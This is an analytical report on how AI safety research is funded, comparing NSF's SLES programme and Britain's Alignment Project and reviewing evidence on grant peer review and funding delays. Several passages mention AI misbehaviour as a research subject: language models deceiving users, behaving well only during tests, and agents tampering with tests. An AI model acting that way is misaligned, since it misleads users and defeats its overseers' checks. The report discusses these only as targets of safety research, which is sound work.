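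The programme could have put less emphasis on machines. NSF wrote in its synopsis that safety might require new ways of "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting" what models had learned, but none of the 20 titles mentions interpretability. The organisers of the 2025 workshop seem to have noticed how narrow the portfolio was, because they announced that the meeting would discuss themes from the wider AI community "to broaden the scope of SLES".

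### The end of the programme

The programme had no third round. The solicitation had two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme without listing a later call. The workshop report calls 2023 and 2024 the "first two iterations", which suggests a hope for more. Zhao and Zhang said in 2024 that they planned to ask NSF for further support when their grant ended, but they will probably have to apply to another programme.

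FindGrants, a company that helps applicants write proposals, lists the Nebraska and Augusta project under a new award number, 2612141, with up to $400,000 and an end date of July 2027. Most likely, a researcher changed universities and took the remaining money along, rather than receiving a renewal, because the abstract describes the original project and still credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy.

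Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of SLES. The closest thing is the workshop report, but it discusses the field rather than how well each project did. It is also hardly independent, because Rajeev Alur, who organised the workshop, leads the kitchen-robot project. It is too early for a final verdict anyway. Arizona State's part of the reinforcement-learning project is due to run until September 2027, according to the university's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, and CPS-VO gives the same end date for Purdue's project and for Cornell and Georgia Tech's.

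An evaluator would have to exclude results that predate the grants. *Testing and Debugging Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles in Near-Collision Traffic Scenarios* (Zhang, 2025) presents a method that shrinks recordings of test drives by 34 to 77 per cent, which makes it quicker to test a car's software. That figure apparently comes from a paper published in 2022, two years before Purdue's grant began. Brown's slides also include a 2021 paper on checking whether an AI system shares a person's values. Such work might have led reviewers to trust these teams, but SLES didn't pay for it. A better measure would be to compare what the winners published after their awards with what the narrowly rejected applicants went on to do. NSF has the names of both groups, and its agreement with the donors gave them access to the proposals too.

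## How does Britain's Alignment Project combine public and donated money?

The British government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Like SLES, it combines public and donated money, but it gives backers more ways to contribute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs it. Unlike NSF, AISI does AI safety research itself. It has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

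The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had made smaller grants before. Its first scheme paid for 20 projects on protecting society from AI failures in places such as hospitals and energy grids, according to AISI's *Grants*. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project.

### The backers and their money

The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million, and researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

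The coalition includes public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. Its philanthropic backers include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are also members, so some companies building advanced AI are helping to pay for research into its dangers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is not listed as a member.

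Only three backers seem to have published figures for their contributions. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and Canada promised up to 1 million Canadian dollars, a little over £500,000. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced the size of the whole fund but not its own share. The British government doesn't appear to have published its share either, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of public to donated money, although they can for SLES. It is also unclear whether the £27 million total includes the AWS credits. If it does, up to £5 million of the total is computing time and can't be used for salaries.

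Even the original £15 million, about $20 million, was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British public funder in the coalition, had already announced its own £59 million AI safety programme.

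### How AISI chose the first projects

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Applicants started with an expression of interest, whose main sections came to at most 1,200 words: 500 on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on what the project would produce and when, and 200 on the budget. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI set out five criteria, and an application had to meet them all. The project had to be relevant to alignment. By contrast, SLES had been open to work on any system with a machine-learning component. The project also had to be feasible, original and "actionable", with clear results that other people could use, and the team had to look able to deliver it.

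Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote that AISI's alignment team had reviewed all the expressions of interest with Irving's help (Irving, 2025). The timetable allowed a week for this, so the reviewers can't have had long for each one.

Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI. The sponsor advised on the methods, risks and budget, but could not sit on the panel that assessed the finished application, because AISI wanted to stop sponsors from arguing for proposals they had helped write. The panel made recommendations and a selection board decided, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI doesn't appear to have published who sat on either body, or how many members worked for AISI or for the backers.

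About one applicant in 13 won a grant, a much lower success rate than NSF's. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because a 1,200-word application takes far less work than a 15-page NSF proposal, so more people will take a chance on applying.

AISI gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, although those on the shortlist had already received advice from their sponsors. Unlike applicants rejected by NSF, most of those rejected by AISI have no reviews to forward, so a donor looking for good projects among them would need AISI's help.

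### Where the donated money goes

The Alignment Project works more like a shared application process for several funders than a single fund. AISI told applicants that the funding agreement would be between their institution and "the funder(s)". It recommended 4 to 6 months for projects that AISI funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for projects in the scheme generally. It also warned that the rules on publishing results could depend on which funder supported a project. These distinctions suggest that the money does not all go into one government account first.

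Canada's contribution apparently stays in Canada. The Government of Canada (2025) provided it through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity. According to Davidson (2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*), CIFAR reserved it for Canadian research. CIFAR is funding four projects under its own safety programme, at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs $660,000, leaving $340,000 of the $1 million. That would pay for a second year of only two projects, unless CIFAR found more money or reduced the later grants.

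OpenAI set no such limits. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) and said its money would not influence the selection process. The grant would allow the scheme to fund more of the projects AISI had already vetted. A company that sells AI has good reason to stay out of the selection, because research on the dangers of its products would be less convincing if the company had picked it.

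Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that helps donors fund science, is helping to administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI hasn't said whether Renaissance pays the researchers directly or passes the money to AISI. If Renaissance pays them directly, OpenAI has used AISI's judgement without putting any money into a government account.

AWS contributes computing credits instead of money. The credits probably cost AWS less than their face value, especially if researchers spend them on computers that would otherwise be idle. They are valuable to a team that trains or tests large models, but a mathematician working on a proof may have little use for them.

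Companies can receive private investment instead of a grant, and the investor gets a share of the business in return. An investor who hopes to profit is not really a donor, even if the company does useful safety research. British subsidy law may be one reason for this arrangement. AISI told firms that they might be ineligible for a grant if they had received more than £315,000 in certain government subsidies over three years, but private investors can still support those firms.

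AISI's rules give backers a say in which projects to fund, as each "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". CIFAR's money went only to Canadians, and OpenAI said it would not intervene in the selection process. For the other backers, there seems to be no public record of who scored applications, who paid for which project, or whether a backer could insist on a project that AISI disliked. This matters most for the AI companies. Anthropic has backed the scheme from the start, but the size of its contribution and its role in the selection, if any, are not public.

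### Raising money after the review

Open Philanthropy committed its money to SLES before anyone had applied, whereas the Alignment Project announced £12 million of its £27 million after AISI had reviewed the applications. In November 2025 Irving publicly appealed for donors, writing that about 100 applications were very promising but the scheme was £13 million to £17 million short. Adding the original £15 million suggests that funding all 100 would have cost £28 million to £32 million, or about £300,000 each.

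At that price, OpenAI's gift would pay for about 19 projects. If the whole £27 million went in grants to the 60 winners, the average grant was £450,000 and the gift paid for about 12 projects. The averages may differ because AISI favoured larger projects, or because the £27 million includes computing credits and investments as well as grants.

A donor that joins late can better judge what its money will add. OpenAI could see that AISI had found good proposals it couldn't afford, whereas Open Philanthropy had to guess how much NSF would spend on safety research without its gift. Another donor or the British government might have funded the proposals if OpenAI had not. But about 40 shortlisted projects went unfunded even with the extra money, so each donor's contribution probably allowed more projects to be funded, unless most of the 40 had been rejected for quality.

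AISI's rules also limit how much of a grant goes to overheads. Under *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, an institution can claim 20 per cent of its labour costs for overheads without further paperwork. Labour is only part of a project's direct costs, so at least 83 pence of each pound (1 / 1.2) is left for the research, compared with 67 cents of each dollar at the 50 per cent rate used earlier to illustrate an NSF grant. A university that wants to claim more for overheads can submit its own calculation, which AISI checks. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the university normally has to spend the money before it can claim it back.

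### What the projects study

One of the 60 awards went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should judge claims without pursuing aims of its own. A third component tracks where information on the web came from and how much to trust it, so that the system can distinguish facts from opinions.

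Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its direction and research focus. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and there is no sign that the advisers chose the winners. But AISI doesn't appear to have explained how it handled Bengio's case.

Another award went to a team led by two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. In one well-known auction design, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. The economists want to find similar rules for AI systems. They are particularly interested in memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget things, while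 an employer can't do that with staff. For instance, a system that forgets each conversation might be less able to sustain a deception across many conversations.

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, one of the four researchers funded by CIFAR, is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a tester who tries 100,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). But at 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot would give dangerous advice about 100 times daily. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events. A common technique is to test mainly the situations most likely to cause trouble, then correct the estimate for how seldom they occur in normal use.

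All three projects are about the behaviour of advanced AI, which only a minority of SLES projects studied. The economists would probably have struggled with NSF's application format, because they are proposing a theory and have no specific system to validate as safe.

### The missing second round

In February 2026, AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI had changed the notice on the scheme's website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

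The £27 million may have run out. In February the government described it as available for research and said another round would follow. AISI has since written that it awarded over £27 million in the first round alone. If so, a second round would have needed new donations or more public money.

AISI had also lost some of the people who ran the scheme. In June 2026 Irving and colleagues announced in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that they were starting a non-profit to do alignment research. Its founders include two other members of AISI's alignment team, and more of the team planned to join. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving had given family reasons for leaving, and agreed to remain an adviser. Nobody has publicly linked the departures to the missing round, but AISI relied on its alignment team to read 800 applications and would find that hard to repeat with fewer experienced people.

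### Comparison with SLES

| | SLES | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the topics? | NSF, after negotiations with Open Philanthropy | AISI, with guidance from outside advisers |
| Who reviews? | Outside experts picked by NSF staff | AISI researchers at the first stage, then a separate panel; backers may add their own reviews |
| Who decides? | NSF staff | A selection board, though backers may apply their own criteria |
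| Who may apply? | American universities and non-profit organisations | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country, subject to checks |
| What do donors see? | Proposals, panel summaries, anonymous reviews and information from progress reports | No published rule, but backers who score applications must be able to read them |

AISI chose its topics with more specific aims than NSF did. Applicants had to address either how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, or how to build systems that don't try. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI said it deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Researchers could propose other topics if they persuaded AISI's specialists that these were relevant. This arrangement suits donors who share AISI's view of the problem, but those who think AISI has overlooked something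 important might do better with a funder whose reviewers hold a wider range of opinions.

The wider eligibility also matters in practice. LawZero could not have applied to SLES because it is Canadian. AISI welcomed independent researchers too, and offered to pair them with an organisation that could receive the money.

NSF put its donors' rights in writing and barred the donors' employees from taking part in projects. AISI's application guidance has no similar ban. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to let AISI "and partners" process the data in their forms, but AISI did not tell them which partners would read their proposals or what those partners could do with the ideas. That could deter researchers whose work is critical of Anthropic or OpenAI.

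## Do agency reviewers choose good AI safety research?

Most research on grant review suggests that agency reviewers are good at spotting weak proposals but poor at ranking strong ones. Nobody seems to have tested this on the AI safety proposals that NSF received. The best evidence comes from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, has decades of reviewers' scores.

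### What a donor gains

A foundation that lets NSF choose which proposals to fund gets reviewers it would struggle to find itself. SLES funded work on power systems, household robots, graph neural networks and chatbots, and few foundations employ people who could check the mathematics in all of these areas.

NSF also tries to keep out reviewers with a stake in the result. It made SLES applicants list everyone connected with their project, including unpaid collaborators and advisory committee members, and NSF staff used the list when choosing reviewers. The donors had no vote, so nobody could fairly accuse Open Philanthropy of using SLES to reward its friends. Rejected applicants also get the full reviews, which can help them improve their next proposal.

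Critics doubt that academics from the wider discipline understand the purpose of AI safety research. An expert in control theory can check a proof about a drone, but may never have thought about why a chatbot might behave well only during tests. They also suspect that general review criteria reward polished writing, famous applicants and side benefits such as summer courses.

The first problem is worse in a young field. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, reports that NSF has had difficulty recruiting reviewers for small research communities and fast-moving technologies. AI safety is both small and fast-moving. As a first step, NSF plans to revise its conflict-of-interest rules. If it relaxes them, it could use more specialists, but its review would lose some of the independence that attracts donors.

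### Do high scores predict good research?

NIH ranks applications by percentile, and a lower number is better. Among more than 130,000 grants it awarded between 1980 and 2008, those with better scores led to more papers and citations. Grants that scored 10 points worse received about 15 per cent fewer citations, even among applicants with similar publications, earlier grants and universities. So reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

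Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed these data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half about 54 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even among grants with the best possible score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

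The two results are compatible because citation counts vary so much between grants. In the full set, the average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Fifteen per cent of 291 is about 44 citations, which accounts for roughly (44/574)², or 0.6 per cent, of the variation. This is close to what Fang and his co-authors found.

An agency that makes thousands of awards will therefore do better by following its reviewers' scores, but a donor to a programme the size of SLES can't count on the same benefit. With 20 grants, chance alone would typically move the average by about 128 citations (574/√20), three times the effect of a 10-point better score.

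Both analyses covered only grants that NIH funded, so neither can show whether reviewers rejected better proposals. They also measured success by papers and citations, which show whether other scientists used the work. A method for detecting deception in AI systems might prevent a lot of harm but get few citations, particularly if most of its users work at companies and don't publish.

The NIH data offer some encouraging evidence about agency staff. About 1 per cent of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, so staff must have made an exception for them, and these grants did better than expected from their scores. This is a small and unusual group, but NSF's programme officers have more freedom than NIH's to depart from reviewers' ratings. The National Science Board's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) recommends giving NSF's officers as much power as possible over decisions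 and the mix of projects. A donor may benefit more from a good programme officer than from a good review panel.

### How far reviewers agree

If reviewers could recognise the best proposals, they should mostly pick the same ones. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. It concluded that the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

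*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a 2017 presentation to NIH by two members of the team, Carnes and Pier, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After the panels discussed the applications, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A programme officer who watches one panel reach consensus could easily mistake that for evidence that the panel is right, even though another panel might have reached a different decision.

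The applications were unusually hard to tell apart because NIH had eventually funded all of them, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes. A real competition also includes bad proposals, which reviewers agree about more often. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. Some of the disagreement is about how to score an application rather than about the science in it. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports Pier's team's finding that reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses gave very different scores.

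An agency can reduce this noise by asking more people. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 people reading each one. The study estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. Three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Discussing the proposals might have helped, but these scientists never met to do so.

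The usual formula for the reliability of an average score is *R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the reliability of one reviewer. Forscher's figures imply that *r* was only about 0.08. More recently, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found higher values of *r*, between 0.18 and 0.29. They also cite an early study of NSF that found values of 0.17 to 0.37.

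| Number of reviewers | Reliability of their average score if *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.75 |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. NSF's recent move to a minimum of two reviewers takes its reviews further from that threshold. Another item in FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NSF is also using panel discussions for proposals whose scores vary. This is a sensible way to save time, but when a proposal has only two reviewers, they may agree by chance.

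Reviewers agree much more in some schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* describes high agreement among experts in a European Union grant scheme, even before they met to settle on a score. Disagreement isn't always a fault. Hesselberg's team point out that reviewers with different expertise may notice different things, and that a panel in perfect agreement might be too alike to catch each other's mistakes.

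Forscher's results do support the complaint about famous applicants. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count papers and past grants. They agreed least about the significance of the research, which would take 17 to 21 reviewers to rate with a reliability of 0.5. If a panel can agree on who has published more but not on whether a problem matters, it will tend to fund the applicant who has published more. This is bad for AI safety, where some people with good ideas are new to academic research and a donor cares most about significance.

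### Are unusual ideas marked down?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school, for which researchers had submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers and hid applicants' and reviewers' names from each other. Random assignment let the team separate the effect of a reviewer's expertise from the quality of the proposal.

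A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but highly novel proposals scored lower. Critics of agency review would predict this, although Boudreau's team could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. On a ten-point scale, the closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant reviewers did. The most likely reason is that experts see more flaws, since the pattern did not suggest that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

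Boudreau's result weakens the explanation that NSF's reviewers favoured robots because they understood them. If control theorists dominated the SLES panels, the result suggests that they would have judged robotics proposals more harshly than proposals on language models, yet NSF funded far more projects on physical machines. Perhaps few people proposed work on language models, or perhaps the criteria shaped the list of funded projects more than the reviewers' backgrounds did.

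### One proposal, scored on six criteria

Suppose a young professor wants to detect when a language model is deceiving its user. The professor's team will train several small models to give false answers in certain situations, though the models can answer correctly in others. It will record the models' internal activity and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell deceptive answers from honest ones from this activity. Then it will test the probe on a model that learned to deceive in a different way.

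A rival team proposes a monitor that stops a warehouse robot before it hits someone. The table gives both proposals invented marks out of five, first on NSF's two general criteria and then on the four it added for SLES. NSF doesn't ask reviewers to add up marks like this, but the averages make the effect of the criteria easier to see.

| Criterion | Deception probe | Robot monitor |
|---|---|---|
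| Intellectual merit | 5 | 4 |
| Broader impacts | 4 | 4 |
| *Average of the general criteria* | *4.5* | *4.0* |
| Components | 5 | 5 |
| Rationale | 3 | 5 |
| Safety Plan | 2 | 4 |
| Validation | 3 | 5 |
| *Average of the SLES criteria* | *3.25* | *4.75* |
| Average of all six | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The probe scores well on intellectual merit because a positive result would be new and surprising. A reviewer might still lower the score slightly because the professor has a short record.

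The probe should easily beat the robot project on broader impacts, since undetected deception by widely used AI systems could do far more damage than a warehouse accident. But the criterion has no scale for the size of a harm, and the robot team can point to safer workplaces and a training scheme for technicians. In the National Science Board's survey, only 53 per cent of respondents thought the broader impacts criterion was clear, compared with 96 per cent for intellectual merit. People often treat broader impacts as secondary, so summer courses probably don't decide who wins. But reviewers who give the criterion little weight will also give little weight to the danger that the probe is meant to reduce.

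The Components section is easy for both teams. The Rationale is harder because it has to define safety precisely. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) explains that detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which nobody has an agreed way of doing. The professor can define deception as a false answer to a question that the model answers correctly elsewhere, but a reviewer may object that this includes ordinary mistakes.

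The demand for precision does some good here. Suppose the team promises that its probe will catch 95 per cent of deceptive answers and flag only 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 honest answers, so more than nine in ten of the answers it flags are honest. A team that has to work this out before applying will probably aim for a much lower rate of false alarms, or use the probe only to select answers for closer review.

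For the Safety Plan, the robot team can specify the lighting, the floor and the robot's top speed. The professor has to assume that models that learn to deceive on their own look the same inside as models that researchers trained to deceive, but the project's main purpose is to find out whether that is true. An applicant who admitted this would lose marks, so a less honest one might bury the assumption.

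For Validation, the professor has the advantage of inexpensive experiments on real language models. But the tests mostly use deception that the team planted, so they can't show that the probe would catch other deception.

The programme's limits could also help or hurt the probe. NSF's interest in interpreting what models have learned would count in its favour. NSF also ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy, which removed some competitors that might have looked strong under the general criteria. However, it excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. NSF probably meant outside attackers, but a reviewer could decide that a model that deceives its users is an adversary too.

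The professor could get higher marks by narrowing the project. A tool that checks whether a chatbot gives the same answer to a question under different conditions would be easy to define and test, but it would teach researchers less about deception. The SLES criteria help when an applicant could make a vague idea precise, but they hurt when the idea is vague because nobody understands the problem yet.

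### What Open Philanthropy found among NIH's rejects

In 2016 Open Philanthropy directly compared its judgement with an agency's. NIH's Transformative Research Award is for risky, unconventional research, and NIH agreed to tell that year's unsuccessful applicants that they could send their proposals to Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*, 120 did so, more than half of all applicants for the award.

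A core team of four read all 120 abstracts and chose 73 proposals to study more closely, spending three or four hours on each evaluation. They sent some finalists to outside experts. Open Philanthropy funded four projects for a total of $10.8 million, including $6.4 million for a trial of a cancer vaccine in pet dogs.

Open Philanthropy's team found "very little correlation" between its evaluations and NIH's. NIH had advanced 44 per cent of the 73 proposals to the second phase of its review, and 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's final 15. *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants* (Youngs, 2017) suggests that this was because NIH wanted research that might overturn accepted ideas, while Open Philanthropy wanted the largest benefit to humanity.

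Noise could also explain much of it. Even when two panels want exactly the same thing, the expected correlation between their scores is only √(*R*₁*R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the panels' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.5, and if both are 0.2, as Forscher's team estimated for three NIH reviewers, it is 0.2. NIH had also taken its 12 favourites out of the pool beforehand, which would weaken the correlation further.

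Open Philanthropy's reviewers later ranked the abstracts of NIH's 12 winning projects blind, and gave them an average of 3.6 out of 5. All 12 would have passed Open Philanthropy's first stage, and at least one reviewer ranked two-thirds of them "super high". NIH's choices therefore looked good by Open Philanthropy's standards. The exercise is better evidence that an agency leaves worthwhile projects unfunded than that it picks bad ones.

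A more worrying finding for a donor is that many proposals were rather conventional, although the programme was meant to attract unconventional ones. Open Philanthropy's team speculated that scientists write cautiously because they expect a panel to review their proposals. If so, a donor who reads an agency's rejected proposals will still miss the boldest ideas, because scientists left them out. Neither Open Philanthropy nor NSF appears to have published a similar comparison for SLES.

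### Would AI safety specialists choose better?

Youngs writes that some deserving projects probably went unfunded even after Open Philanthropy's review, and that its staff disagreed about which. Specialists in AI safety also disagree about which projects are best. Baig and colleagues asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals, with four people reading each one, to build a test of whether AI models can judge research. When two researchers had read the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

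The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall agreement with people outside the pair didn't improve (it was 49 per cent), much as Pier's panels had failed to converge with each other. But when a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgement after the discussion, it matched outsiders' preferences 68 per cent of the time. For the final test, the team kept only confident judgements with a clear gap between the scores, and estimated agreement at 77 per cent. Specialists can apparently recognise a large difference in quality when they feel sure of it, but most of the decisions a funder has to make don't meet those conditions.

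These figures may understate how well experienced grantmakers choose. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and sometimes judged work outside their area. An AI model wrote all the proposals, which may have made them more alike than real applications.

In 23 per cent of cases of disagreement, the researchers expected different things to be true, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Misreading a proposal accounted for 17 per cent, and not knowing earlier work for 9 per cent. Reviewers with more expertise would know more of the earlier work, but they still couldn't know how AI systems will behave in ten years. Hesselberg's team similarly found that in Norway, reviewers picked for their knowledge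 of a subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than others did.

Funders can't yet rely on AI to choose the research either. The best AI model that Baig's team tested matched the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time.

The advantage of specialists is that they can ask the donor's question, which is whether a project makes a disaster less likely. NSF reviewers ask whether it is good science with benefits to society. Averaging more reviewers' scores evens out personal quirks, but it can't correct an error that all the reviewers share. If everyone on a panel thinks that deception by AI systems is science fiction, the panel will reject the probe whether it has three members or 20.

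AI safety specialists may also share errors, such as overrating a fashionable approach, because many of them know each other, have read the same arguments and have worked at the same few organisations. These ties make it hard to find a reviewer who has never worked with the applicant or competed with them for a job.

The funders are also a small group. The head of an AI policy organisation looked up the grantmaking staff of five large AI safety funders and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This critic also complained that the funders judged most applications for policy work without written criteria. The critic's organisation had relied on donors in this field, and funders may assess research grants more formally. But applicants rejected without written criteria have little to appeal to, whereas NSF's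 criteria are public, even if its reviewers apply them unevenly.

A mixed panel could avoid the main weaknesses of both groups by having safety specialists judge whether a problem matters and academics from the wider discipline check whether the method works. Boudreau's results give some support to including at least one close expert for each proposal. His team judged that the closest experts' rankings were more meaningful than the average of a larger, less expert group, especially among the best proposals. But close experts also give lower marks, so if a safety specialist reads the deception probe and nobody equally close to the subject reads the robot monitor, the probe could score a point lower because its reviewer knows more. A programme officer can reduce this problem by using each reviewer's ranking of the proposals they read instead of comparing raw scores.

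## How long does the money take to reach researchers?

NSF spent about a year negotiating with the donors before it invited proposals for SLES, and it announced the first awards about eight months after that invitation. For its own call in 2025, Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving an application. The negotiation and the fixed deadlines explain more of this gap than slow reviewing does.

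Donated money can be delayed at four stages. The donor and the agency have to agree on terms, researchers have to wait for an application deadline, and the funder has to choose among the proposals. The award then runs for a few years, during which the researchers mostly follow a plan they wrote before it began.

| | SLES, first round | SLES, second round | Alignment Project | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
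|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the partnership | About a year | Covered by the same agreement | Not published | Not needed |
| Opening of the call to the deadline | 88 days | 323 days | 42 days | Rolling review until the call closed |
| Deadline to award | 158 days, to the announcement | 259 days, to the start of two projects | About 160 days, to the announcement | Goal of two weeks for a first reply, then about two months |
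| Length of award | Up to three or four years | Up to three or four years | 6 to 24 months, usually one year | Usually 6 to 24 months for a single project |

NSF posted the SLES call on 27 February 2023, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. It announced the first winners on 31 October 2023. They had probably heard some weeks earlier, because NSF had planned to pay for their projects from its 2023 budget and that fiscal year ended on 30 September. The timing of the second round is less certain. CPS-VO lists two projects from that round as starting on 1 October 2024, but NSF may have told the researchers long before then.

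### Negotiation and deadlines

NSF made 82 partnership agreements with 52 outside organisations in fiscal 2023, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, so inexperience doesn't explain the year of negotiation with Open Philanthropy. But the subject was unfamiliar to NSF, and the two sides had to agree on the topics as well as the legal terms. A foundation that returns for a second programme can presumably start from the first agreement.

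The year of talks behind SLES led to only two rounds and about 20 awards. The same delay would matter little to a programme that ran for a decade. A donor can also make direct grants while the lawyers negotiate.

Researchers can also wait months for a deadline, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the computer scientist who wants to catch AI agents tampering with tests had the idea on 27 May 2023, a day too late for the first SLES round. The next deadline was nearly eight months away. If the project started on 1 October 2024, like the two projects CPS-VO lists, the scientist would have waited 16 months. Reviewers and NSF staff would have had the proposal for at most eight and a half of those months.

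That is close to the worst case. An idea that came at a random time between the two SLES deadlines would have waited about 118 days on average, half the gap between them. Anyone who had an idea after January 2024 could not apply. The Alignment Project had only one deadline, and the UK AI Security Institute has not opened the second round it promised for summer 2026.

A rolling call avoids this problem while it is open. According to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), applicants would send 300 words, hear back within about two weeks and, if the answer was encouraging, write a full proposal. If writing the proposal took a month, they would have a decision in about three and a half months. Open Philanthropy would still have to complete its legal checks before paying. The call was open for only part of 2025, so a researcher who had an idea while it was closed would have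 had to find another way to apply.

### How fast was Open Philanthropy in practice?

Open Philanthropy's figures are goals, and it loosened one of them. It first aimed to decide within roughly two months "of your application". In a later version of the call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the two months start when it receives the full proposal. A private funder can also run short of staff time. Open Philanthropy warned people who applied after the 15 April closing date that replies would be slower than normal, because its staff had mostly moved on to later stages of the work.

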